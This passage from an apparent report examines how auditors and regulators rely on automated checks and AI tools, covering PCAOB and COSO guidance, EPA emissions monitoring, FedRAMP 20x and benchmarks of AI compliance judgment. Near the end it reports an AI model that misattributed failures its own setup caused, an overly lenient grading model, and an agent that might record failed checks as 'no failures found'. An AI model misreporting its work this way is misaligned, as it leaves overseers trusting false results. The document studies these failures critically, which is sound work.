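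By 2024, testing whole populations had become an ordinary part of some audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB and approves its standards. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) summarises the PCAOB's research on how auditors analyse electronic data. Auditors mostly used such analysis to identify risks, for example by examining every sale and spotting something odd about one customer. Some also used it to test the details of every item in a population, especially for revenue, inventory and journal entries, which are the individual postings in a company's books. Use varied between firms and even across audits by the same firm. In November 2025, a PCAOB board member told an advisory group that audit firms were using AI to assess complete populations of journal entries, according to the PCAOB's *Fall 2025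 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025).

Some evidence suggests that AI improves audits. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Anastassia Fedyk et al., 2022) used employees' résumés to estimate how much each of the 36 largest US audit firms had invested in AI. It associated a one-standard-deviation increase in that investment with a 5% lower likelihood that a client would later have to correct its accounts. This evidence is indirect, because firms that invest in AI may be better run in other ways, and a correction happens only if someone finds the error. The study also predates most use of language models in auditing and doesn't isolate control testing.

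### Errors that remain after full testing

Testing all 40,000 invoices removes sampling error because none are left untested, but it does not remove errors in the test itself.

An automated test of every transaction can miss violations that a closer check of a small sample might reveal. Suppose company policy requires a director to approve any purchase above $10,000, and an employee avoids this by splitting an $18,000 purchase into two invoices of $9,000. Software that compares each invoice with the limit will pass both. If 400 of 40,000 invoices came from purchases split this way, the software would report no failures, although the true failure rate would be 1%. A reviewer who read the emails behind 59 randomly chosen invoices would have about a 45% chance of picking at least one of the 400.

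If a better test caught 80% of the 400 bad invoices and wrongly flagged 2% of the 39,600 good ones, it would still produce alarms to investigate.

- It flags 320 bad invoices and misses 80.
- It also flags 792 good invoices.
- About 71% of its 1,112 alarms are therefore false.

Investigating the alarms at 15 minutes each would take 278 hours. The company could raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but it would then miss more bad invoices. The number of alarms is also a poor estimate of the number of failures, because here it is nearly three times too high.

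Checking a few of the passed invoices won't reliably reveal the faults the test missed. Only about 0.2% of the passed invoices are bad, so a random sample of 59 would contain none of them about 89% of the time. A low elusion rate in document review can mislead in the same way. Planting known faults in a copy of the data is more efficient. If the test catches all 59 planted faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of faults of the kinds planted. This covers split invoices only if someone thinks to include them in the planted set.

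### The PCAOB's amended evidence standards

In June 2024, the PCAOB adopted amendments to two of its standards, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on how auditors respond to risk. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For a calendar-year company, the first affected audit covers 2026 and will normally finish in early 2027, so there is still little experience with them.

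The PCAOB wanted to reduce the risk that auditors would run a sophisticated analysis and issue an opinion without enough evidence. The main changes, as listed in the notice from the SEC, affect four parts of an auditor's work:

- The amendments specify what auditors should consider when they investigate items that a test of details has identified.
- An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes has to achieve each of them.
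- Auditors have specific duties to check electronic information that the company received from outsiders and passed on to them.
- The text puts more emphasis on controls over information technology and on using sufficiently detailed data.

The duty to investigate matters most for full-population testing. According to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, auditors must determine whether the identified items, individually or together, indicate errors in the accounts or weaknesses in controls. An auditor who runs software on all 40,000 invoices can't report complete coverage without investigating the 1,112 items the software flagged.

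A new paragraph of AS 1105, .10A, requires auditors to check outside information, such as purchase orders and shipping documents from other companies. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over that process.

Commenters on the rule asked for guidance on implementing this paragraph, and the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxed it. An auditor may be able to skip the separate testing after considering the risk of material error, the information's importance to the audit, and the results of other procedures. The auditor must conclude that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. If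 so, the PCAOB will not treat the missing test as a violation, though the auditor must still take due care and document the work. Two weeks later, the PCAOB (2025) published staff guidance with worked examples.

The policy statement is reasonable for a bank file that arrives through a locked connection, but much less helpful for information that an AI tool has processed. If a model misreads an amount while copying scanned purchase orders into a table, the error has the same effect as an unauthorised edit, even though nobody tampered with anything. An auditor should probably treat that as a modification and should hesitate to call it a remote possibility without a measured error rate. The paragraph also doesn't cover the company agent's own conclusions, since those don't come from outside the company. They fall under an older requirement that the auditor evaluate whether information produced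 by the company is good enough for the audit.

According to the SEC's notice, the amendments don't address matters specific to artificial intelligence, or how an audit firm should decide whether a tool is appropriate under its quality control system. They set no acceptable error rate for a model and no rule on how soon to retest it after an update. CalCPA notes that there is no formal safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would protect an auditor from criticism for using AI. Firms therefore assume that the existing standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly.

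As of November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed no project to write a standard specifically on AI. It did list planned staff guidance on how companies use "super intelligence" in financial reporting and how auditors use it in their work. The PCAOB doesn't define this term but uses it where one would expect "AI", so the guidance will probably cover ordinary AI tools. On November 2, 2026, the SEC approved changes to the PCAOB's quality control standard that take effect on December 15. Amendments to AS 2201 take effect the same day. They revise one paragraph on planning and add one new paragraph, but do not change the rules on automated controls.

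PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job, according to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026).

### What COSO asks of AI that tests controls

In February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026), which applies its general framework to generative AI. The guidance starts from the idea that a model's outputs are "claims requiring validation", and it recommends asking whether simpler software would do the job more reliably. Simpler software is often more reliable for a three-way match on neatly structured invoices.

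The guidance sorts the uses of generative AI into eight types, such as extracting data from documents and summarising information. The closest to control testing is scanning activity for anomalies, which is continuous auditing with a less predictable tool. The company should set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, then test the tool against past cases and track its precision and recall. Two people should approve any change to the detection logic. Any instruction from staff to ignore a certain kind of alarm should expire on a set date. These are good measures against alarm floods because they make it harder to silence a noisy tool permanently without anyone noticing.

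Emett also recommends monitoring the monitoring tool. In one of the guidance's examples, a tool that looks for duplicate suppliers stops finding matches because someone has entered new suppliers in a local currency format. The tool produces no error message, so a manager who sees no alarms might assume there are no duplicates.

COSO sets higher expectations for evidence when management "relies" on AI, meaning that it uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial control is well designed or works. The company should then keep a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version. It should be able to explain how it chose its samples and how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show how the control operated. The guidance describes five ways to validate such a system, which a company can combine:

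- People can redo the AI's work, either in full or for a sample chosen according to risk.
- Testers can run the system on a prepared set of cases, including unusual ones.
- The company can compare the answers of independent models, or compare the AI with a fixed algorithm.
- Software can watch the outputs for anomalies or gradual changes.
- An outside party can review or certify the system.

COSO's category of non-reliance is too broad, though. One of its examples is a company whose AI suggests matches between journal entries and documents and whose employee then re-performs "all or a sample" of them. If the employee redoes all of them, the company isn't relying on the AI. If she redoes 25 of 40,000 and finds no mistakes, the company is relying on the AI for the other 39,975, and up to 11% of the matches could be wrong. COSO allows proportionately less evidence for non-reliance, which would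 be hard to justify in the second case.

COSO's guidance also suggests that the meaning of a control failure may have to change for AI. A company would set tolerances for several qualities, such as accuracy and data leakage, and judge the system against all of them instead of recording a pass or fail. This is more realistic than expecting a model never to make a mistake, but it makes an attestation harder to interpret. "The control worked" could mean that the agent stayed within a 4% error tolerance, and a customer would need to know that figure to decide how much to rely on the statement. The guidance doesn't propose specific tolerances, and it has no legal force by itself, although auditors and managers already use COSO's framework for section 404.

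### Standards for AI or standards for any technology

Some people inside the PCAOB have argued that auditors need more direct guidance on AI. A working group recommended in 2024 that the board focus on the use of AI in public company audits, according to the PCAOB's *A Study by and Recommendations From the Technology Innovation Alliance Working Group*. The PCAOB's *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality* argues that clear expectations encourage auditors to use technology effectively. Christina Ho, then a board member, told a finance executives' event in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind and called for guidance on "model validation, documentation, and quality control", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Technology and AI were also a main theme of the 71 comment letters the board received on its priorities in 2026,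 according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*.

Without guidance, cautious firms may avoid tools that would catch more errors because they fear criticism from inspectors. Other firms may carelessly describe a language model as an "automated control", test it twice and not test it again for a year.

The best argument for technology-neutral standards is that standards take years to write. The PCAOB began its research on data and technology in 2017, proposed the latest amendments in 2023 and adopted them in 2024, and most of the first full audits under them will finish in 2027. A standard written for the language models of 2017 would have been useless by then. The PCAOB similarly defends its amendments as principles that can adapt as technology changes. A separate AI standard would also have to define AI, which has already caused problems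 for the drafters of Rule 707.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because Ho asked for guidance based on principles, not a detailed rulebook. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, has already taken this approach for auditors of financial statements. In October 2026 it issued a practice aid that covers both companies' and auditors' use of AI. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the aid distinguishes AI from standard automation and explains how the difference may affect the auditor's risk assessment. Under the aid, the partner in charge of an audit should understand the AI tools the team uses and confirm that the firm has approved them. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion. The AICPA's standard-setting board was also considering guidance on generative AI and AI agents,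 according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

Neutral standards with specific guidance are probably the better choice, since a careful auditor applying AS 2201 already reaches the right answer about an AI control. But the standard needs one change. Its presumption that an automated control is lower risk if the general IT controls work is sound only for software that applies a known rule the same way every time. The PCAOB could limit the presumption, and benchmarking, to such controls without defining AI. An auditor who wanted to rely on any other automated control would have to measure its error rate.

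## Regulators that accept data straight from machines

Auditors test a company's automated controls before relying on them. Some regulators go further and treat a machine's output as the official account of whether a firm complied. US power plants have reported their emissions this way since the 1990s. The US government is now doing something similar for cloud services. It also planned a version for software suppliers but revoked the plan within five months. UK regulators tried the idea with banks but never put it into live use.

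### Power-plant emissions

The Acid Rain Program limits the sulphur dioxide (SO2) that US power plants emit. A plant needs one allowance for each ton it emits, and plants can trade allowances. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that allowances keep a consistent value only if each plant's emissions figures are accurate. A plant whose monitor read 5% low would need only 95 allowances for every 100 tons it emitted.

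Most plants run a continuous monitoring system in the smokestack. Part 75 of the EPA's regulations sets the conditions for accepting its data, starting with certification. The EPA has 120 days to review a complete application and can disapprove a monitor that fails the performance requirements. The plant may use the monitor's data in the meantime, but a disapproval makes those data invalid from the start.

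Three kinds of test then continue for as long as the monitor is in use:

- Every day, the plant feeds the monitor gases of known concentration, one near the bottom of its range and one near the top. If an SO2 reading is off by more than 5% of the range, the monitor is normally "out of control" and its data don't count until it passes again.
- Every quarter, the plant repeats the exercise with gases at three levels.
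- Once or twice a year, a test crew measures the stack gas with an EPA reference method while the monitor is running, at least nine times.

Plants must also keep written procedures for the daily and quarterly tests, including how long to inject each gas, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher that reprints the rules.

The comparison with the reference method treats errors in the plant's favour differently from errors against it. Suppose nine pairs of measurements average 400 parts per million (ppm) by the reference method and 388 ppm on the monitor, and their differences have a standard deviation of 9 ppm.

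- The mean difference is 12 ppm.
- The 95% margin of error on that mean is 2.306 × 9/√9, or 6.9 ppm.
- The "relative accuracy" is (12 + 6.9)/400, or 4.7%, which is well within the usual limit of 10%.

The monitor passes, but 12 is more than 6.9, so its low readings are unlikely to be due to chance. The plant must therefore multiply its later readings by 1 + 12/388, or 1.031. If the monitor had read 12 ppm too high, the plant would get no correction and would have to keep using up allowances for pollution it hadn't emitted until it fixed the monitor.

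Missing data get similar treatment. Under eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, a plant must supply a substitute figure for every hour in which it burned fuel without a valid, quality-assured reading. For SO2, the standard figures become harsher as the monitor's record gets worse:

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
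| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

"Recent" means the last 720 hours of valid readings. If a monitor with 96% availability is down for 30 hours, and the 90th percentile of its recent readings is 520 ppm, the plant must report at least 520 ppm for all 30 hours, even if it usually emits 400. A plant that burns several fuels can calculate separate substitute values for each fuel. According to J. J. Keller's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, it can group hours when it burns a mix of fuels with those for the dirtiest fuel. A plant doesn't need substitute values if a certified backup monitor covers the gap, under a provision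 that J. J. Keller also reprints.

Without these rules, an operator could switch off the monitor before burning dirtier coal. They aren't watertight, though. A plant with a good record can fill a 20-hour gap with a plain average, which may be lower than what it really emitted. (Plants with scrubbers must also show that the scrubber was working.)

Each plant has a designated representative, a named person who submits its quarterly data. The representative must also send accuracy-test reports to regulators who ask for them, according to J. J. Keller. The representative certifies under penalty of law that they have asked the people responsible and believe the data to be true, accurate and complete. This certification is much like a lawyer's certificate of reasonable inquiry in discovery. Nobody expects the representative to know what the stack emitted at a particular hour, because the tests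 of the monitor are supposed to establish that.

If a certified monitor passes its tests, its data count as the plant's emissions, which comes close to a safe harbour for an approved tool. The weakness is that the plant knows when the yearly test will happen and usually pays the test crew. A plant could take better care of its monitor on test days, much as carmakers have built vehicles to pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road.

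The database company could copy most of this regime. Each night, its tool could also check a dummy database with encryption switched off, which would serve the same purpose as the test gas. Twice a year, an engineer could inspect some databases by hand on the same night the tool checks them. A night without a valid reading would count as a night with encryption off. If six of the 181 checks failed to run, the July statement would have to report 175 good nights out of 181, not 175 out of 175.

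### Cloud services under FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies. Under its older process, Rev5, a provider describes its security in a plan that often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages, and an outside assessor reviews it every year, though the system can change between reviews. In March 2025, FedRAMP launched a replacement, 20x.

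*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes the first pilot, which ran in the spring and summer of 2025. Isaac Teuscher took part in it, leading the submissions for several cloud products. Each cloud service had to have seven security capabilities, called Key Security Indicators, which were broken down into 51 requirements. Software collected most of the evidence directly from the provider's systems and displayed it on live dashboards. A machine-readable file replaced most of the written plan.

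FedRAMP's goal was to automate validation for at least 80% of requirements, which would leave about ten of the 51 for people to check. Some requirements are much easier to automate than others. A script can confirm that a service has protection against denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm it with traffic. Another requirement is to design systems "to minimize the attack surface", and no single setting shows whether a system meets it. An automated check would have to measure something else instead, such as the number of open network ports. A provider could therefore reach 80% by automating the easy requirements and still leave the most important judgments to people.

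Teuscher's team needed only one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and reused evidence from earlier audits. This is encouraging, but it is one participant's experience, and Teuscher had previously worked for a company that sells FedRAMP compliance software. The paper doesn't measure how often the automated checks were wrong. It also argues that providers shouldn't worry about a "partial" result on a requirement, because the aim is to assess risk accurately and continuously rather than to get a perfect score. That is sensible if the agencies that rely on the certification read the partial results.

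FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* sets out the detailed duties added in the second pilot. Providers had to validate the indicators for machine-based resources at least every seven days, or every three days at the more demanding level. For everything else, such as staff procedures, the limit was three months. If a check found a problem, or if the checking process itself failed, the provider had to treat this as a security vulnerability. A provider therefore has to fix and report a broken monitor, but FedRAMP doesn't replace the missing result with an unfavourable one as Part 75 usually does.

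An outside assessor had to examine the validation process and not just its results. The assessor's duties included:

- judging whether the automated and human checks were effective, complete and protected from tampering;
- confirming that the checks covered all of the resources on the provider's list;
- establishing whether the processes consistently produced the security outcome that the provider had documented;
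- looking at whether staff actually followed procedures, rather than relying on the existence of a procedure document.

Assessors could use screenshots and other static output only to judge the process that produced them. This is a big change from audits that accept a screenshot of the encryption setting as the evidence. If the database company's tool were checking the wrong database, a screenshot of its results would look fine, while a review of its code and configuration might expose the mistake. Checking coverage against the provider's list would still miss a copied database that nobody had added to the list.

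The provider had to include the assessor's findings in its submission without changing them. The assessor could not recommend for or against certification, because FedRAMP made that decision. Assessors could advise providers on improving their checks, unless this might compromise the assessors' objectivity. FedRAMP waived the related accreditation requirements for the pilot. Such advice probably produces better checks, but an assessor may later have to judge a check that they helped to design.

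The pilot ran from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). The first group, limited to three participants, received authorisations on March 6, and six more providers had received theirs by April 27. Reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what would count as a failure and when assessors had reviewed the code behind the checks. FedRAMP concluded that providers can build automated validation into their existing tools.

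That conclusion is believable, but the participants were a favourable sample. FedRAMP accepted only providers that had passed the first pilot, priority AI services, and "critical need" services such as compliance tools. Its recap gives no error rates for the automated checks, so the pilot shows that providers can produce this kind of evidence but not how often the evidence is right. More worryingly, assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. They had a duty to test the automated checks but no method comparable to the one in Part 75, which specifies the gases, the number of test runs and the largest acceptable error.

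On June 25, 2026, FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 and announced that 20x was no longer a pilot. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 3 as the opening date for Class A applications and August 31 for Classes B and C. Before the launch, FedRAMP had explained that Class A is a pilot level and that Classes B and C correspond to low and moderate security. A pilot for Class D, the highest, was still to come.

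Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that providers must now submit quarterly reports to keep their certifications and must notify agencies of significant changes. Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*, from a compliance vendor, gives the intervals for updating certification data as three months for Class A, one month for Class B and two weeks for Class C. Class C providers must also supply daily figures for up to the past year, where they have them. Daily figures make it much harder to fix a control just before an assessment and break it afterwards.

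As of December 2026, the old and new routes coexist. The consolidated rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. FedRAMP says existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least December 31, 2028.

### Software attestations

US agencies also buy software that runs on their own computers, and for several years they relied on signed statements from suppliers about how they had developed it. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the White House budget office (OMB) to make agencies use only software whose suppliers attest to secure development practices. OMB's first memorandum, issued in September 2022, made a supplier's own attestation the minimum, let agencies require an outside assessment for critical products, and allowed a FedRAMP assessor's assessment to replace the supplier's statement (Executive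 Office of the President, 2022).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that a second memorandum followed in 2023, and that the two directed the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write a common form, which agencies could use but didn't have to. Under the form's instructions from the Department of Homeland Security (2024), the supplier's chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company must sign it. CISA's *Self Attestation Common Form* (2024) warns that wilfully giving false information may be a crime. But no machine records backed the form, and an agency that received one had little way of knowing whether it was true.

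On January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to change this. Its stated reason was that some suppliers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". The order, published as Federal Register's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), set out a sequence of steps:

1. New contract terms would make suppliers send CISA machine-readable attestations, with supporting records and a list of their civilian agency customers.
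2. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and continuously test a sample of them against the supporting records.
3. A supplier whose attestation or records fell short could respond before CISA reached a final view.
4. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by name and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

The order allowed supporting records that people had created by hand, so "machine-readable" didn't mean that a machine had established the facts. A structured file could also contain a false promise. The sampling was more valuable because it would have given someone outside the supplier a reason to look at the evidence.

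President Trump removed these provisions on June 6, 2025. *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025) struck out the whole subsection on attestations. It kept work on NIST's guidance for secure software development but dropped the instructions to add more of that guidance to OMB's requirements and then revise the form. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. It also objected to central management of technical decisions that departments could make better.

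Signed attestations remained compulsory for another seven months, until OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* rescinded both earlier memoranda on January 23, 2026. It repeated the complaint about unproven and burdensome processes almost word for word, and added that the old policy had neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs. Each agency head now decides how to assure security. Agencies may still use the form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a list of their software's components on request.

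The machine-readable system was unproven because it never operated, but that could equally have been a reason to try it on a small scale. People dispute how burdensome the signed form was. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, wrote that the group had not found the attestation especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme produces the evidence anyway. The group's main complaint was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. Smaller suppliers without such programmes may well have found the form more burdensome.

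The administration rejected a central requirement for every supplier, but the reversal doesn't seem to reflect a general objection to machine-readable compliance. The same June 2025 order called for a pilot of machine-readable versions of the government's own cybersecurity policies, and FedRAMP expanded its 20x program under the same administration.

### Bank reporting in the UK

Banks send their regulators many reports, and much of the cost comes from working out what each report requires. In 2018, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England ran a six-month pilot with six financial firms, including Barclays and Santander. The idea was for the regulator to publish a reporting rule as computer code, which each firm's system would run on the firm's own data.

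The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes a prototype built for two rules. One allows no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages to exceed 4.5 times the borrower's income. The other requires a bank to hold core capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The prototype sent code to each firm, ran it on synthetic data, and gave the regulator the result. The underlying data could stay with the firm, though the regulator could request them.

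The team found that people had to add assumptions to turn the written instructions into code, even though both rules are numerical and should have been among the easiest to automate. Suppose a lender sells 10,000 mortgages, of which 1,480 exceed the income limit. At 14.8%, it complies. But another 30 borrowers stay under the limit only because the lender counted one-off bonuses as income. If the regulator's code excludes bonuses, the figure is 15.1% and the lender is in breach. Whoever writes the code has to decide whether bonuses count, which means interpreting the rule.

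The pilot also raised the question of who would be liable for such a decision. Each firm currently interprets the rules for itself and bears the consequences. If a central body wrote the code and got it wrong, hundreds of firms could follow their instructions exactly and still file the same wrong answer. The participants did not resolve this, but they insisted that firms must be able to check their data before regulators receive it. That would be difficult if a regulator could draw data from a firm's system whenever it liked.

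The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* estimated that a large lender spends an average of £450,000 a year on running its mortgage reports and another £700,000 on changing them, excluding technology. No existing product met all the requirements for the new system. The business case was weak for mortgage reporting alone but looked better if the system also covered other kinds of report. Accounting reports were a further problem because accountants sometimes adjust a total by hand, and code that adds up individual loans can't reproduce an adjustment that isn't in any of them.

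Consultants then advised the regulators to keep watching the technology before committing to a way of writing executable rules, and to work first on precise definitions of the data. The FCA's *PA Consulting Digital Regulatory Reporting Review* records that, from the first half of 2020, the FCA and the Bank took their work forward separately. The Bank of England's *Transforming data collection* explains that parts of the Bank's later programme with the FCA and industry evolved into a project called Future Banking Data. That project's more modest plans for 2025/26 included consulting on which underused report templates to delete and building an online portal, according to the Bank of England's *How are we improving data collection?* In February 2026, the Bank's regulatory arm was still asking firms for views on its overall approach, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA DP1/26 Future banking data*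 reports.

The pilot never replaced the reports that firms prepare and sign off. Its code worked on synthetic data, but the regulators still lacked agreed definitions, an answer on liability and a convincing business case.

Shared code has done better in derivatives reporting, where widely used data standards already existed. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, publishes executable versions of several countries' reporting rules. BNP Paribas adopted the code in 2022 and JP Morgan in 2024, according to A-Team Insight. Firms using it told ISDA (2025) that trade repositories, the central databases that collect these reports, had accepted 98.2% of their reports under the EU's revised rules. By contrast, repositories rejected nearly 25% of all reports when those rules first took effect, according to WatersTechnology's *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game*.

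The comparison overstates the advantage of ISDA's system, because the 25% comes from a chaotic launch in which problems at the repositories caused some of the trouble. Acceptance of a report also doesn't show that its prices were right. The code hasn't changed who is responsible, either. DerivSource notes that even firms that delegate their reporting remain liable for its accuracy.

### The regimes compared

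| Regime | Measurement | Check on the instrument | Treatment of gaps | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant emissions | Concentration of gas in the stack, hour by hour | EPA certification, daily and quarterly test gases, and a periodic comparison with a reference method | A substitute figure, usually unfavourable to the plant | Designated representative |
| FedRAMP 20x | Settings and procedures, against the Key Security Indicators | Outside assessor or, for some services, FedRAMP | The provider must treat a failed check as a vulnerability | Provider submits the evidence, assessor reports findings, FedRAMP decides |
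| Software attestation form | None; the supplier describes its own practices | None (the January 2025 order would have had CISA test a sample) | Agencies reject incomplete forms | Chief executive or authorised employee |
| UK bank reporting pilot | Mortgage and capital ratios, from synthetic data | Not settled | Not settled | Firms remain accountable for their data; liability for the code not settled |

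Both regimes in use require someone to examine the instrument as well as its readings, and both make the firm responsible for a failed reading. Those are sensible conditions for any machine-generated attestation. But four cases aren't enough to show that these conditions caused the regimes' success, especially since the software plan ended because of a policy change rather than a failed test.

The regulators also started with requirements they could measure. The EPA could demand accurate SO2 figures because chemists already had a reference method for measuring it. The success of Part 75 is therefore good evidence that regulators can rely on a well-tested instrument, but very weak evidence that they could rely on a machine's judgment about whether a company followed its own policy.

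Some regulators have stopped short of the automation they wanted. FedRAMP kept a three-month cycle for non-machine resources and still requires expert judgment in its assessments. The UK pilot struggled when a rule needed interpretation or an accountant had adjusted a figure by hand. Both cases suggest that requirements are hard to automate when people interpret them differently.

The database company's encryption control is easier to bring under a regime like Part 75 than its control over approved staff, because an engineer can inspect the encryption setting and check the tool's answer against a definite one. The staff control has no such reference method. The best available substitute is a panel of people who read the access policy and decide each case independently, and their disagreements would limit how precisely anyone could measure the agent's errors.

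## Experiments on AI systems that assess other systems

Researchers have tested how well AI models judge compliance with the EU AI Act by comparing their answers with those of a panel of legal experts.

### Language models against legal experts

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess their compliance before putting them on the market. By one estimate, this costs €7,500 per system, which helps explain the interest in using language models to do the assessment. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the first open test of how well models do this.

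Companies rarely publish their compliance files, so the team had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems. Each excerpt concerns one article of the Act, on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Six people, a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, then scored the excerpts from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high), with three people reading each one. Ten language models did the same task with very similar instructions, but only the people could consult outside sources.

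| Model | Agreement with the experts' median score | Average size of error, in points | Average lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

The agreement figure is a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A positive lean means the model was more lenient than the experts.

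Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. That is impressive, but a one-point error can still change the outcome. If a company sets its pass mark at 3, scoring a 2 as a 3 could turn a failure into a pass, while scoring a 4 as a 5 would be harmless. These measures of agreement don't show how often a failure would become a pass, so a customer can't calculate a false-positive rate from them.

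Some models' leniency is more worrying. o3 mini scored higher than the experts' median on 54% of the excerpts and lower on only 2%, even though the team wrote the instructions to discourage models from being too agreeable. When the team told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but did worse on all three other measures. A company therefore can't count on strict instructions to fix a lenient agent.

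The experts often disagreed too. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect, and one excerpt about a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Agreement rises to 0.786 without two of the six experts, who leaned strongly in opposite directions, but Marino and colleagues kept everyone's scores. The experts chose the middle of the scale 18% of the time, but a company that has to attest either that it complied or that it didn't has no middle option.

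Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 are different statistics, so the higher figure doesn't show that Gemini is a better lawyer than the experts. A median of three scores also cancels out some of each person's quirks. A fairer test would compare each expert with the other two, and the model with the same pairs. The median isn't necessarily the right legal answer either, since no court had yet interpreted the Act.

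The sample is also small for measuring how often a model wrongly passes an excerpt. The team steered about 80 excerpts towards a breach. Even if a model had passed none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. For any one article, with about 16 such excerpts, it could be as high as 17%.

The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and would probably score higher, but they couldn't resolve the experts' disagreements about what the law requires or tell from an excerpt whether the documentation is true. A provider could describe human oversight that doesn't exist, and Marino and colleagues warn that providers might manipulate their documents to get a favourable result. The same problem arises when the database company's agent reads an email in which a manager claims to have reviewed everyone's access.

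### Performance on longer assessments

AIReg-Bench tests a single judgment about a short document. A real assessor also has to decide what to examine, run the tests and notice when a test has gone wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by the standard for its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In a later test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met the employee standard.

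In a pilot experiment assessing other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

A compliance agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the database company's agent can't log in on 40 of the 181 nights. If it reports 40 encryption failures, an engineer will investigate and find the login problem, but probably nobody will if it treats the empty results as "no failures found". Testers should therefore deliberately break the agent's tools and see whether it reports that it couldn't complete the check.

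There is also evidence that AI can assess complicated work very well. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper on reviews of unpublished academic papers. Former journal editors, who didn't know who had written each review, preferred the AI's reviews to those of well-paid experts in a large majority of cases. An AI judge did too. Peer review is somewhat like auditing, because the reviewer looks for faults in someone else's account of their work. But the editors were choosing the better review, and the better one can still miss a fatal error. A court would want to know how many known errors each reviewer found.

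### Preference for an AI model's own output

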